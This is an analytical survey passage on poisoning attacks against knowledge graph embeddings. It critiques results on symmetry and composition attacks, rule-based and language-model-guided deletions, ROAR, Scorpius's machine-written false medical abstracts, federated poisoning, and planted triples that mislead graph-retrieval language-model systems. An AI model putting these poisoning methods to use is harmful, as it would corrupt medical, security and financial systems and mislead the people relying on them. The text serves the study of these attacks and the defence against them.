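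This assumption does not suit DistMult. A DistMult triple can score highly without x ∘ r being close to y. Also, if has_affiliate always reverses affiliated_with, the entity products are identical for both relations, so training should give both nearly the same embedding. The assumption would give (1.25, 2.5) as the inverse to search for, when the real inverse is near (0.8, 0.4). The assumption fits ComplEx better, because the reversed relation in ComplEx is the conjugate, and a complex number with absolute value 1 multiplied by its conjugate equals 1.

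#### Choosing the decoy

One way to choose the decoy is the soft truth score, which measures how well a model's scores obey a rule on a scale from 0 to 1. Let a be the sigmoid of the score for the rule's condition, called the body, and b the sigmoid for its conclusion, called the head. The soft truth of "body implies head" is

ab − a + 1

If the body scores 0.9 and the head 0.2, the result is 0.18 − 0.9 + 1 = 0.28. This is low because the model scores the condition as likely true but the conclusion as likely false. The attacker picks the decoy with the lowest value. If the body scores only 0.1 and the head stays at 0.2, the result is 0.92, because a rule cannot fail when its condition is false. For composition, a is the product of the sigmoids for the two facts in the body.

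In DistMult, the soft truth of a symmetry rule cannot fall as low as 0.28. The body and head are the same triple with subject and object swapped, so they always have the same score, a. The soft truth is then a² − a + 1, which has a minimum of 0.75 at a = 0.5. The method therefore just selects decoys that the model scores as half plausible.

Bhardwaj and colleagues tried two other ways to choose a decoy. One takes the entity ranked just below the target's correct answer, which is likely to have a similar score. The other takes the entity with the greatest cosine distance from the correct answer, because it is unlikely to be connected to the target.

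In a composition attack, the attacker must also choose the connecting entity, such as Account7. Bhardwaj and colleagues choose the one with the highest soft truth score, reasoning that it satisfies the pattern and so should help the decoy. But the score equals 1 − a(1 − b), and b is fixed once the attacker has chosen the decoy. The highest score therefore belongs to the entity with the smallest a, whose connecting facts the model scores as least plausible. That entity satisfies the rule only because the rule's condition looks false. Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude from their results that this step could be better, but they do not identify this reason.

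### Which patterns worked

The targets were test facts that a model ranked in the top ten. On WN18RR, each model had between 1,195 and 1,369 targets. Each target had one decoy for its subject and one for its object, so a symmetry or inversion attack planted up to two facts per target, and a composition attack up to four. The table gives the targets' MRR on WN18RR, showing only the most damaging variant for each pattern.

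| Attack | DistMult | ComplEx | ConvE | TransE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.36 |
| Random neighbouring facts | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.28 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.24 |
| CRIAGE | 0.87 | – | 0.90 | – |
| Symmetry | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| Inversion | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.25 |
| Composition | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.53 |

Symmetry attacks did by far the most damage to the multiplicative models. Choosing the decoy by cosine distance worked best against DistMult (0.57, against 0.66 for soft truth), which fits the limitation of soft truth in that model. Soft truth worked best against ConvE and tied with the next-ranked entity against ComplEx. On FB15k-237, the best symmetry attacks lowered the MRR from about 0.6 to between 0.46 and 0.53, while inversion and composition attacks did about as much damage as random facts.

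Bhardwaj and colleagues state that their attacks outperformed the earlier ones in all cases, but their figures include two ties with the attack by Zhang and colleagues, at 0.24 for TransE on WN18RR and at 0.51 for ComplEx on FB15k-237.

#### Attacks that improved TransE

Some attacks on TransE had the opposite of the intended effect. All three composition variants raised its MRR on WN18RR from 0.36 to between 0.53 and 0.57. The symmetry attack that chose decoys by soft truth raised MRR to 0.57 and Hits@1 from 0.03 to 0.36.

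Bhardwaj and colleagues argue that adding composed relations improved TransE's predictions in general because the model is sensitive to composition and WN18RR contains no composed relations. In support, they found that the decoys rose as well as the targets. Their explanation does not cover the symmetry attack, which also raised TransE's MRR, from 0.65 to 0.74 on WN18. Two of the three composition variants lowered the MRR on that dataset.

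The low Hits@1 before the attack suggests another possible explanation. TransE can represent a symmetric relation only by making r nearly zero. The query (s, r, ?) then leads back to s, so s ranks first and the correct answer second at best. Planted facts that pushed r away from zero would remove s from first place and let the correct answer rise. *Bringing Light Into the Dark* reports good Hits@10 for nearly all models on WN18RR's symmetric relations, which is consistent with correct answers ranking just below first. The published experiments do not test this explanation, and it could account for only some of the targets.

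#### Inversion with and without inverse relations

The inversion attacks were weak on WN18RR and FB15k-237, as expected, given that the makers of both datasets had removed inverse relations. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment on WN18, which retains them. On WN18, inversion was the most effective attack on ComplEx, lowering its MRR from 0.99 to 0.84, while the best symmetry attack lowered it to 0.89.

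DistMult and ConvE hardly reacted to inversion attacks, even on WN18. DistMult's MRR fell from 0.82 to 0.79, and random neighbouring facts lowered it to 0.80. The algebra used to choose the inverse relation probably gave the wrong one, so the small drop is weak evidence that DistMult does not use inverse relations. If DistMult gives a relation and its inverse nearly the same embedding, planting a fact with the true inverse should lower the MRR about as much as a symmetry attack, which lowered it to 0.50.

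### Does a successful attack reveal a learned pattern?

Bhardwaj and colleagues propose using these attacks to understand the models as well as to test their security. They reason that if a model is sensitive to a pattern, an attack that exploits that pattern should work. Even if they are right, a successful attack does not prove that the model is sensitive to the pattern, because the attack could have worked for other reasons.

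The symmetry attack on DistMult works because the model's scoring formula ignores direction, so raising the score of (Bob, affiliated_with, Karl) also raises the score of (Karl, affiliated_with, Bob). The same would happen with "owns", a relation that is never symmetric. The weakness is real, but it comes from the formula and not from anything DistMult learned from the graph, so an analyst could have predicted it without training a model.

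TransE is an even clearer counterexample. *RotatE* (2019), which introduced the model of that name, states that TransE cannot model symmetric relations, yet a symmetry attack lowered TransE's MRR from 0.36 to 0.24. Bhardwaj and colleagues explain that the planted fact (Bob, affiliated_with, Karl) pulls Karl's embedding towards Bob + affiliated_with, which changes the score of Karl's link to Joe. This can happen without the model having learned symmetry, because it only requires a planted fact that moves Karl's embedding. The attack by Zhang and colleagues, which does not use inference patterns, lowered MRR by the same amount.

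*RotatE* also states that ComplEx cannot infer compositions, but the composition attack lowered ComplEx's MRR on WN18RR from 0.89 to 0.82. Adding random neighbouring facts lowered it to 0.84, so most of the drop may come from adding facts about the target's entities, whatever those facts are.

Failed attacks are no easier to interpret. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that composition attacks were weak because models are biased towards shorter patterns. Another possible reason is that the method for choosing the connecting entity favours implausible facts. In a dense graph such as FB15k-237, the target may also have too much other support for a few planted facts to matter.

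A better control would keep everything about the attack except the pattern. Researchers could plant (Bob, r′, Karl), where r′ is an unrelated relation, and compare its effect with that of (Bob, affiliated_with, Karl). They could also separate the targets by relation. A model that had learned which relations are symmetric should be vulnerable to a symmetry attack on "allied_with" but not on "owns". The published results combine all relations, so they cannot show this difference.

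#### How common the patterns are in the benchmarks

Bhardwaj and colleagues warn that the evidence is limited. They write that no study formally measures which inference patterns the benchmark datasets contain, so claims about what models infer, including their own claims, are hard to verify.

That was not entirely true even then. In 2020, *Bringing Light Into the Dark* had counted patterns in three datasets. It classed a relation as symmetric, for example, if at least 97% of its facts had their reverse in the graph. In *Pattern Over-Generalization of Knowledge Graph Embedding*, Kim and Kim (2026) counted every composition rule with at least one complete example. The first three columns of figures come from the 2020 study and the last two from Kim and Kim.

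| Dataset | Symmetric relations | Antisymmetric relations | Composed relations | Composition rules with an example | Share with ten examples or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WN18RR | 3 of 11 | 7 of 11 | 1 of 11 | 35 | 88.6% |
| FB15k-237 | 3 of 237 | 205 of 237 | 147 of 237 | 5,873 | 65.3% |
| YAGO3-10 | 2 of 37 | 30 of 37 | 3 of 37 | 318 | 52.8% |

WN18RR therefore contains zero compositions according to Bhardwaj and colleagues, one by the 97% threshold and 35 by the count of single examples. The explanation that composition attacks improved TransE by supplying a missing pattern needs at least some qualification.

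Even a single example could matter. Kim and Kim argue that TransE and several later models apply a rule everywhere after one example. In TransE, suppose that one example fits perfectly, so that x + r₁ = y, y + r₂ = z and x + r₃ = z. It follows that

r₁ + r₂ = r₃

The equation no longer contains the entities, so any other pair connected by r₁ and then r₂ must also satisfy r₃, whether or not that is true. In FB15k-237, for example, only a few examples support the rule that if a film's writer acted in another film, the two films belong to the same series. A person would not apply this rule to every writer who also acts.

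Real embeddings don't fit their facts perfectly, because they have to balance many that conflict. To see how serious the problem is in practice, Kim and Kim compared the scores of true and false conclusions from such rare rules. In TransE, the average distance for true conclusions was 0.927 times that for false ones, so the model barely separated them. Kim and Kim's own model, PogRE, needs many examples before a rule holds everywhere, but it only reduced the ratio to 0.869.

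If they are right, a composition attack could succeed because of a rule that has only one example in the whole graph. The model would rely on the rule even though it is not a general feature of the data. An attacker might also be able to teach TransE a new rule by planting one complete example of it, although none of the experiments here tested this.

#### What a controlled dataset would show

Bhardwaj and colleagues call for datasets that test specific patterns to varying degrees. Researchers could generate pairs of graphs that differ only in whether one relation is symmetric, then run the same attack on both. If the attack did equal damage in both graphs, its success would come from the model's formula or from the extra facts about the target. If it worked only in the symmetric graph, that would be good evidence that the model had learned the pattern from the data. DistMult should produce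 the first result, while ComplEx could produce the second.

Varying the number of examples would show how much evidence a model needs. Researchers could include a composition rule once, ten times or a thousand times, and make it true in all cases or only half of them. If Kim and Kim are right, TransE should respond to the attack after very few examples, and it should respond almost as strongly when the rule is often false.

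A generated graph would also let researchers tell whether the search was weak or the model had not learned the pattern. They would know the true inverse of every relation and could use it directly to plant facts. If DistMult then reacted as strongly to inversion as to symmetry, the weak result on WN18 would have come from the algebra used in the search. Trouillon and colleagues' synthetic graph is a small example of this design, but they used it to test predictions, not attacks.

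## Attacks that use only the training graph

White-box attacks need the model's embeddings, which someone like Karl is unlikely to have. A black-box attacker who has only the training graph has to work out from its facts which one a prediction depends on. If Karl can identify the one payment whose deletion stops the model from linking him to Joe, then that payment's importance was visible in the data, and this part of the model's behaviour follows from regularities in the graph rather than a peculiarity of its embeddings.

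The attacker still needs a copy of the graph, which can be hard to get. Anyone can download Wikidata, but a regulator's records of accounts and payments are private.

### Finding the decisive fact with rules

The attack by Betz and colleagues uses abduction, reasoning from an observation back to the facts that would explain it. It first runs AnyBURL, a program that learns rules from a graph, for 100 seconds. Like eXpath, AnyBURL gives each rule a confidence, the share of the rule's predictions that are correct.

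The researchers allow only short rules, because earlier work suggested that embedding models may not represent longer paths well. A rule's condition may be a path of two facts, or a single fact about the same two entities as its conclusion, as in "if X is a related form of Y, then Y is a related form of X". It may also name particular entities, as in "if milk contains a nutrient, then so does cheese".

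For each target, the attack finds the rules that predict it from facts in the graph and picks the one with the highest confidence. Suppose one rule links people to the owners of accounts they pay into, with a confidence of 0.6, and another links people who share an address, with a confidence of 0.4. If both predict that Karl is affiliated with Joe, the attack uses the first. That rule applies because of two facts, (Karl, paid_into, Account7) and (Account7, owned_by, Joe), and the attack deletes one of them at random. This takes about 0.05 seconds per target. Because the attack applies each rule only once, it can miss a stronger explanation that chains several rules.

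To add a fact, the attack replaces one entity in the chosen fact with a random entity that never occurs in that role. The result might be (Karl, paid_into, Lisbon).

The table shows the targets' MRR on WN18RR under the corrected ranking procedure. The white-box row gives the best of seven methods in each column.

| Method | Deletion: DistMult | Deletion: ComplEx | Deletion: ConvE | Addition: DistMult | Addition: ComplEx | Addition: ConvE |
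|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only retraining | 0.992 | 0.981 | 0.998 | 0.993 | 0.983 | 0.999 |
| Best white-box method | 0.237 | 0.272 | 0.174 | 0.890 | 0.887 | 0.927 |
| AnyBURL | 0.244 | 0.278 | 0.175 | 0.876 | 0.874 | 0.878 |

The rule-based attacks had no access to the model, yet they matched the best white-box deletions and slightly beat the best white-box additions. On FB15k-237, where retraining alone causes most of the drop in MRR, rule-based deletions again did about as well as white-box deletions, lowering DistMult's MRR to 0.82.

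The tie on WN18RR is less surprising because many targets there have their own reverse in the training data. The rule about related forms, which has a confidence of 0.92, leads to the reversed fact for every model, including ConvE, where cosine similarity misses it.

Betz and colleagues conclude that symbolic methods can partly explain trained embedding models. Their experiment supports this better for the facts that the rules select than for the rules themselves. One target is that cheese contains carbohydrate, and the rule about milk, with a confidence of 0.86, selects the fact that milk contains carbohydrate. If deleting that fact weakened the prediction about cheese, the model would have needed the fact, but perhaps only to learn that carbohydrate is a nutrient. Surrogate rules at least imitate a model's scores, whereas AnyBURL does not use the model at all.

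### Lowering accuracy across the whole graph

Rules can also guide an attacker who isn't targeting a particular prediction. In *Untargeted Adversarial Attack on Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2024) tried to lower performance on all test facts without knowing what those facts were. They learned rules with a neural program called NCRL and kept the 50 most confident rules for each relation. They then scored each fact in the graph by the confidence of the rules that correctly predict it, and deleted the facts with the highest scores.

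Betz and colleagues delete part of a rule's condition from the training graph, so the rule no longer predicts the target. Zhao and colleagues delete the rule's correct conclusions, so a model has fewer examples to learn the rule from.

To choose which facts to add, the researchers took the ten least confident rules for each relation and made them worse by replacing one relation in the condition with another that often occurs with the same entities. They then added facts that the altered rules predict. One of their examples is the false rule that people are born in the country where they studied, which would add the fact that James Cameron was born in the USA.

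In the main experiment, the attacker could change 10% of the training graph, or about 8,700 facts on WN18RR. A fraudster would probably change far fewer. The table gives Hits@10 on WN18RR as a percentage. RNNLogic is a link predictor that learns and applies rules.

| Change to the graph | DistMult | ComplEx | TransE | RNNLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.9 | 55.8 | 49.9 | 52.5 |
| Random deletions | 48.3 | 51.2 | 45.2 | 46.6 |
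| Rule-based deletions | 44.9 | 47.4 | 42.4 | 36.3 |
| Random additions | 51.6 | 54.5 | 47.1 | 50.0 |
| Rule-based additions | 47.7 | 52.4 | 43.2 | 42.7 |

Deleting random facts accounts for more than half of DistMult's loss, and using rules to choose which facts to delete adds 3.3 points. On FB15k-237, using rules adds only about one point.

RNNLogic lost 31% of its Hits@10 to the rule-based deletions, twice the share lost by the three embedding models. If the embedding models depended only on the same rules, their losses should have been about as large. The comparison is imperfect, though, because NCRL, also a rule-based predictor, lost nothing to these deletions on WN18RR.

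Much of the damage from planted facts also doesn't show up in Hits@10. DistMult's MRR fell from 0.39 to 0.24 after the rule-based additions, but only to 0.33 after the deletions. Many correct answers must have dropped from the top of the list but stayed in the top ten, possibly because the planted answers ranked above them. Zhao and colleagues conclude that most models withstand additions better than deletions. For DistMult and ComplEx on this dataset, that holds for Hits@10 but not for MRR.

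An attacker with the graph can also train a substitute model on it. In *Mind The Margins*, Memariani, Sharma and colleagues (2026) ranked facts by how far each scored above its strongest competitors for the same query, then edited between 2% and 10% of the graph. Deleting facts from the middle of this ranking usually did the most damage. The pattern was broadly the same when they ranked the facts with several substitute models, without using the model under attack, so it does not seem to depend on one scoring function. Their evidence that the ranking beats random choice is weaker, because they compared one random selection with five guided ones and reported whichever did the most damage. A guided selection would usually win that comparison by chance alone.

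Memariani, Sharma and colleagues also found in *When Confidence Turns Against You* that a fact's score is a poor guide to its influence. In dense graphs, corrupting facts with fairly high scores tended to do the most damage. Corrupting the highest-scoring facts often did less damage, perhaps because many other facts support them. In sparse graphs such as WN18RR, corrupting low-scoring facts often did the most damage.

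### Choosing facts with a language model

*Exploiting Pre-Trained Language Models for Black-Box Attack against Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced PLM-Attack, which compares facts by their wording. A language model pretrained on a large body of text turns each triple into a list of numbers, and the attack then selects a neighbouring fact similar to the target. This is like instance similarity, except that the numbers come from the language model. The researchers also trained the language model further on random walks through the graph to capture some of the graph's structure.

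A language model also brings in knowledge from outside the graph. *Does Pre-trained Language Model Actually Infer Unseen Links* (2023) points out that such models can complete a graph with links they learned in pretraining, without inferring them from the other facts. A successful attack with a language model is therefore weaker evidence than a successful rule-based attack that the decisive fact could be found from the graph alone. The method may also work less well when entities are identified only by account numbers, which carry no meaning.

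*LLMAtKGE* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to choose which fact to delete or add and to write out a reason. Some entities have too many facts for one prompt, so a filter first uses the language model Llama3-8B to compare each neighbouring fact with the target and keeps the closest ones. The researchers trained this filter to judge whether triples are true, and gave it information about each entity's wider surroundings in the graph. A second language model, Qwen3-8B, then answers a multiple-choice question about which fact to delete. For additions, it chooses a replacement entity from a list of well-connected entities two or three steps away.

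The prompt includes a worked example that recommends deleting the reverse of the target fact, (telephone, verb group, call). The printed reasoning supports option 1, the reversed fact, but the printed answer is 3, presumably by mistake. The example steers the language model towards the kind of fact that matters most in WN18RR, but it explains little of the result, because DistMult's MRR fell to 0.24 without the example and 0.21 with it.

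The table gives the targets' MRR after deletions, as Li and colleagues report it.

| Method | WN18RR: DistMult | WN18RR: ConvE | WN18RR: TransE | FB15k-237: DistMult | FB15k-237: ConvE | FB15k-237: TransE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Influence functions | 0.30 | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| AnyBURL | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
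| PLM-Attack | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| LLMAtKGE | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.64 |

LLMAtKGE did more damage than the other attacks to DistMult and ConvE on WN18RR. It was not consistently the strongest on FB15k-237, where its deletions hurt DistMult barely more than random deletions did. Its additions were generally weak. On WN18RR they lowered DistMult's MRR only to 0.92, while AnyBURL's lowered it to 0.86. The clearest exception was TransE on FB15k-237, where LLMAtKGE's additions lowered MRR to 0.65, compared with 0.74 for random additions.

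The LLMAtKGE figures for WN18RR also appear to combine results from two prompts. The DistMult and ConvE figures match the results of a prompt without entity descriptions, and the TransE figure matches those of a prompt with them. Without the descriptions, TransE's MRR was 0.73, the same as for random deletions. Picking the better prompt for each model after seeing the results makes the method look stronger than it is.

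### Why figures from different papers do not compare

In this table, influence functions do no better than random deletions for ConvE on WN18RR, with an MRR of 0.86. Bhardwaj and colleagues had reported 0.22 for the same method, model and dataset. The two papers' results are close for DistMult (0.30 and 0.28) and the same for ComplEx (0.29), so the problem seems specific to ConvE.

Bhardwaj and colleagues chose targets separately for each model, whereas Li and colleagues used only facts that all four models ranked first. That shared set could be very small on WN18RR if the new TransE model ranked as few facts first as the earlier one. But the choice of targets can't be the whole explanation, because on the same ConvE targets, AnyBURL's deletions lowered the MRR to 0.22 and LLMAtKGE's lowered it to 0.14. Most of those targets therefore each depended on a single fact that the rerun of influence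 functions failed to find.

The rerun may have mistakenly used a different calculation from the one named. Its figure of 0.86 is close to the 0.87 and 0.88 that Bhardwaj and colleagues obtained on ConvE with two versions of instance similarity, though this could be a coincidence.

The two black-box studies probably ranked the answers differently too. Li and colleagues probably used the original filter, because random deletions lowered DistMult's MRR on FB15k-237 to 0.66 in the new table, which matches the original procedure of Bhardwaj and colleagues and not the corrected one.

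These differences are as large as many reported improvements. For deletions against DistMult on WN18RR, AnyBURL's MRR is 0.24 in the study that introduced the attack and 0.29 in the later one, while LLMAtKGE's lead over it is only 0.08. Comparisons within one paper are safer because the methods share targets and a filter, but they still depend on the paper's reruns of earlier attacks. LLMAtKGE's result of 0.14 on ConvE looks like a huge advance over white-box attacks when compared with 0.86 for influence functions, but a small one when compared with the 0.17 that Betz and colleagues measured for the best white-box method. The second comparison also mixes two sets of targets.

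### What the language model's reason explains

Li and colleagues present the language model's written reasons as explanations of the attack. For the target (feverish, derivationally related form, pyrexia), the language model chose to delete the reversed fact because, it wrote, the two facts reinforce each other. This is a sensible hypothesis, and it fits DistMult, whose formula gives both facts the same score. But the language model had no information about how DistMult had learned the target. It would give the same reason for the same deletion against TransE, which the chosen deletions affected far less, so the reason cannot explain the attack's effect on both models.

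The reason given for the addition is less convincing. The language model replaced "pyrexia" with "unfitness" on the grounds that the embedding model might then predict "unfit" instead of "feverish". An embedding model has no access to spelling, so it can connect "unfitness" with "unfit" only through facts in the graph.

A reason can also contain errors that don't affect the choice. In the same example, the language model dismissed (pyrexia, hypernym, symptom) as probably false because it took pyrexia to be the broader term, but the triple records symptom as the broader term. In another case, which Li and colleagues give as an example of hesitation, the language model switches repeatedly between a reversed fact and a copy of the target. It treats the task as finding the most similar fact and tries to infer from the telephone example which answer the user wants, without reasoning about the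 model under attack.

At best, the stated reason explains why the attacker chose a particular fact. The only evidence about the embedding model is how it behaves after retraining, which would be the same if that fact had been picked at random.

An analyst can still treat the reasons as hypotheses and test them. In the pyrexia example, the language model rejected (pyrectic, derivationally related form, pyrexia) because deleting it might not affect the target. The analyst could delete that fact, retrain the embedding model with several seeds and check whether it still makes the prediction. If the reasons were generally right about the embedding model, deleting the rejected facts would do much less damage than deleting the chosen ones across many targets, and this would be true for every model the reasons are supposed to describe.

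## Poisoning larger systems that rely on embeddings

In a working system, the embedding model is usually one step in a longer process. Software may extract the graph from reports or scientific papers, several organisations may train the embeddings together, and a language model may turn the embedding model's output into an answer. An attacker can therefore interfere without editing the graph directly.

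### Questions that take several steps

Suppose a security analyst asks how to mitigate the malware that targets BusyBox and launches distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks. BusyBox is a set of tools found on many small Linux devices, and DDoS attacks flood a server with traffic. The question does not name the malware, so the system has to identify it before it can look for a remedy.

*On the Security Risks of Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (Xi, Du et al., 2023) uses this example to explain how embeddings answer such questions. The system starts from BusyBox and DDoS and applies a trained operator to each, which produces one embedding for malware that targets BusyBox and another for malware that launches DDoS attacks. Another operator combines the two into an embedding for malware that does both, which should be close to the embedding of Mirai. An operator for the relation "mitigated by"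 then converts this into an embedding for the remedy, and the system returns the entities closest to it. The correct answer is to reset the device's credentials.

The system never replaces the intermediate embedding with that of a real entity, so any error in it passes to the next operator. Suppose each operator added a vector for the relation, as in TransE. If the intermediate embedding is at (1.2, 0.5) instead of Mirai's position, (1.0, 0.5), and the vector for "mitigated by" is (0.3, 0.4), the result is (1.5, 0.9) instead of (1.3, 0.9). The original error of 0.2 remains, and an error in the relation's vector could add to it. The operators that Xi and colleagues tested are neural networks, which could make an error larger or smaller. Song, Ma and colleagues (2026) also state in *Robust Knowledge Graph Embedding via Denoising* that disturbances to the embeddings can significantly affect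 later multi-step reasoning.

For the same reason, facts about Mirai can affect the answer even though Mirai is not in the question. A method such as Kelpie, which is limited to facts about the entity in the query, would miss them.

### How ROAR misleads these systems

Xi and colleagues developed ROAR, a group of attacks on multi-step systems. The attacker can add up to 100 false facts to the graph, plant up to two pieces of misleading evidence, or both. To plant evidence, for example, a malware writer might make the malware show an extra behaviour, which the analyst then includes in the question. This is an evasion attack, and it is possible because an outsider can influence the question. An explanation based on training facts would not reveal the cause, since every fact in the graph could be true.

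The attacker has half of the facts in the graph (70% in the threat-hunting tests) and knows the type of embedding, but does not have the trained model. This is enough to train a substitute model and use it to plan the attack.

For threat hunting, the researchers built a graph of 178,000 entities and almost a million facts from public records of software flaws and attack techniques. Their medical graph had 85,000 entities and 5.6 million facts, and they also used FB15k-237 and WN18. They tested attacks on questions that share a certain feature, such as mentioning a sore throat. In some tests, the attacker wanted the system to answer these questions with a chosen answer that it normally ranked low, such as throat lozenges. In others, the attacker only wanted wrong answers.

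For attempts to promote a chosen answer, the table shows the percentage of questions for which that answer ranked in the top five. For comparison, Xi and colleagues adapted the older attacks by Zhang and colleagues and by Bhardwaj and colleagues, and the table shows the better of the two results.

| Question about | Before | Older attack | False facts only | Misleading evidence only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
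| Software vulnerability | 5% | 12% | 55% | 63% | 71% |
| Mitigation | 4% | 4% | 59% | 70% | 72% |
| Diagnosis | 2% | 22% | 37% | 42% | 52% |
| Treatment | 10% | 36% | 86% | 94% | 97% |
| FB15k-237 | 0% | 13% | 62% | 73% | 88% |
| WN18 | 0% | 25% | 50% | 85% | 86% |

The 97% success rate that Xi and colleagues highlight is for treatment questions when the attacker uses both methods. An attack counts as successful if the attacker's treatment ranks anywhere in the top five, so the right treatment may still rank above it. With false facts alone, the rate is 86%.

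When the attacker only wanted wrong answers, using both methods lowered the share of vulnerability questions with the right answer in the top five from 98% to 6%. For treatment questions, the share fell from 78% to 45%.

The study has no control that adds random facts, but one of the adapted attacks never raised the attacker's answer by more than 16 points, so 100 poorly chosen facts seem to do little. Scores for other questions fell by at most 0.05, so an operator who monitored only overall accuracy would probably not notice the attack.

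In the threat-hunting tests, the attacks worked better on questions with longer chains of relations, which Xi and colleagues attribute to errors accumulating from step to step. The attacks worked less well on questions with more separate conditions, since each condition restricts the answer. The results are consistent with accumulating errors, but the researchers did not measure those errors.

The attacks also depend on what the attacker knows. When the substitute model used a different type of embedding, false facts raised the attacker's answer by 14 points instead of 50 for vulnerability questions and by 50 instead of 76 for treatment questions. The attacks were much weaker when the attacker had less than about 30% of the medical graph or 50% of the threat-hunting graph.

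### Countermeasures against ROAR

Xi and colleagues tried removing the facts that fitted the trained embeddings worst, on the assumption that false facts fit poorly. Raising the share of removed facts from 10% to 30% lowered the attack's Hits@5 on vulnerability questions by 0.23 when the attacker used only false facts. But removing 30% also lowered the system's Hits@5 on ordinary vulnerability questions from 1.00 to 0.72, and on ordinary diagnosis questions from 0.87 to 0.67.

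This filter deletes nearly 300,000 facts from the threat-hunting graph to catch at most 100. True but unusual facts also fit the embeddings poorly, and under CRIAGE's formula, facts the model scores poorly tend to have more influence. The filter may therefore remove facts that many correct answers depend on.

They also trained the system on questions that contained misleading evidence, paired with the right answers. This helped against attempts to force a particular answer, especially when the training questions contained more misleading evidence than the attacker used. It helped much less when the attacker only needed the system to be wrong, and it does not protect against false facts in the graph.

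### False papers in the medical literature

Software builds many biomedical graphs by extracting facts from papers, so someone could plant a fact by writing a false paper. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models*, tested this on 3,818,528 abstracts, which yielded a graph of 16,468 drugs, 5,379 diseases and 38,080 genes. The extraction software marks the names in each sentence, finds the grammatical connection between two of them and looks up which relation that connection usually expresses. DistMult, ConvE or ComplEx then ranks the drugs as treatments for a disease.

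The researchers first tested the parts of this chain separately. To test extraction, they took 2,000 drug–disease pairs that had no link in the graph and substituted each pair's names into a real abstract about something else. Four extraction programs each recorded a relation for at least 30% of the pairs. The programs work from the wording of a sentence and do not check whether it is true.

For the embedding models, the researchers added one link between a drug and a disease to the graph. The share of promoted drugs that ranked first for the disease rose from 0.3% to 48.2%, and the share in the top ten rose from 1.9% to 64.3%. The planted link connects the same drug and disease that the model then ranks, and training raises the score of any fact in the graph, so the increase is less surprising than it looks. Bhardwaj and colleagues attempted a harder attack, in which the attacker could not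 add the decoy fact itself.

The full attack, Scorpius, can plant a link elsewhere near the drug and the disease. It chooses the link by combining an influence function, which estimates how much the link would raise the drug's rank, with the model's own score, which indicates how plausible the link would look. Plausible links tend to have less influence, so these two aims partly conflict. Language models then write an abstract that expresses the link. A single abstract moved the drug from the top 1,000 into the top ten for 71.3% of drug–disease pairs.

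Rare and new drugs were easier to promote, probably because few other facts constrain their embeddings. The attack was less effective on larger and more varied graphs, but it still worked on a graph of 120,000 nodes when the filter against false links was lenient.

Yang and colleagues tested that filter at three levels of strictness. Scorpius remained effective at the lenient and medium levels but was much less effective at the strictest, which also rejected many genuine links and made the predictions worse. They also used GPT-4 to screen the abstracts, and 78.2% of the false ones passed even at a strict setting. A newer language model might do better. Human evaluators could not easily distinguish the generated abstracts from human-written ones.

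Yang and colleagues found that a graph built from bioRxiv preprints was easier to poison than one built from peer-reviewed papers, and they attribute the difference to the better quality of reviewed work. The two graphs had the same number of nodes, but the preprints covered only one year, so the preprint graph may simply have had fewer links to support each entity. The comparison also does not show how well peer review keeps false papers out, because the researchers added false abstracts to both collections themselves.

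In other experiments, the researchers tried to promote a drug for all diseases at once. Here they ranked drugs by PageRank, which measures importance from the pattern of links and uses no embeddings, so the results provide no evidence about embedding models.

### Training shared embeddings without pooling data

Federated training could let several banks train a model on all their customers without showing one another their records. In a common version, each participant trains embeddings on its own graph and sends only the entity embeddings to a server. The server combines the embeddings of entities that appear in more than one graph and returns the result for the next round of training.

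*Poisoning Attack on Federated Knowledge Graph Embedding* (2024) considers an attacker who wants a victim's model to predict particular false facts. The attacker cannot read or edit the victim's graph and can affect the victim only through the updates that the server combines. The attack first infers which relevant relations occur in the victim's graph, a loss of privacy that prepares for the poisoning. It then trains a separate model on false facts and uses that model to produce a series of misleading updates.

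Suppose the server averages the embeddings it receives. If the victim places Karl at (1.0, 0.5) and the attacker sends (0.4, 0.5), both get back (0.7, 0.5). In the next round, training on the victim's own facts will move Karl back towards his old position, so one misleading update may not be enough. This may be why the attack adjusts its updates as training proceeds.

With TransE on WN18RR, the attack succeeded in 100% of cases and barely changed the model's ordinary performance. This result is a poor guide to other models, because TransE is unusually weak on WN18RR.

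The usual methods of tracing a prediction also fail against federated poisoning, because they search the victim's graph and the false fact is not in it. The victim could retrain on its own graph alone, with several seeds, and check whether the prediction disappears. If it does, the prediction depended on the shared embeddings, but these may have carried genuine knowledge from another owner rather than poison.

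### When a language model reads the graph

A language model can receive facts from a graph in several forms. RoG, GCR and SubgraphRAG retrieve triples that seem relevant to a question and pass them to the language model as text. Some AI agents write database queries and read the results. G-Retriever passes the language model both text and an embedding that a graph neural network computes from the retrieved triples.

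Methods for explaining graph embeddings are relevant only to systems like G-Retriever, and even for those they need some adapting. Kelpie, for example, trains a substitute for an entity's stored embedding, but G-Retriever computes a new embedding for each question.

Reading the graph at query time makes poisoning faster, because a planted triple can take effect without retraining. It also makes a removal test much easier, since an investigator can delete a suspicious triple, ask the question again and compare the answers.

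In *RAG Safety*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested four such systems on questions about Freebase. The attacker knows the question but not its answer, and can add up to 20 triples to the part of the graph around it, which averages about 4,200 triples. The planted triples complete false chains of facts that lead to plausible wrong answers. The table gives results for 1,628 questions. Its last column shows how often one of the attacker's chosen answers came first.

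| System | What the language model receives | Hits@1: unchanged graph | Hits@1: random triples added | Hits@1: planted triples added | Attacker's answer first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoG | Text | 79.6% | 77.3% | 48.5% | 42.8% |
| SubgraphRAG | Text | 76.7% | 76.3% | 66.2% | 18.9% |
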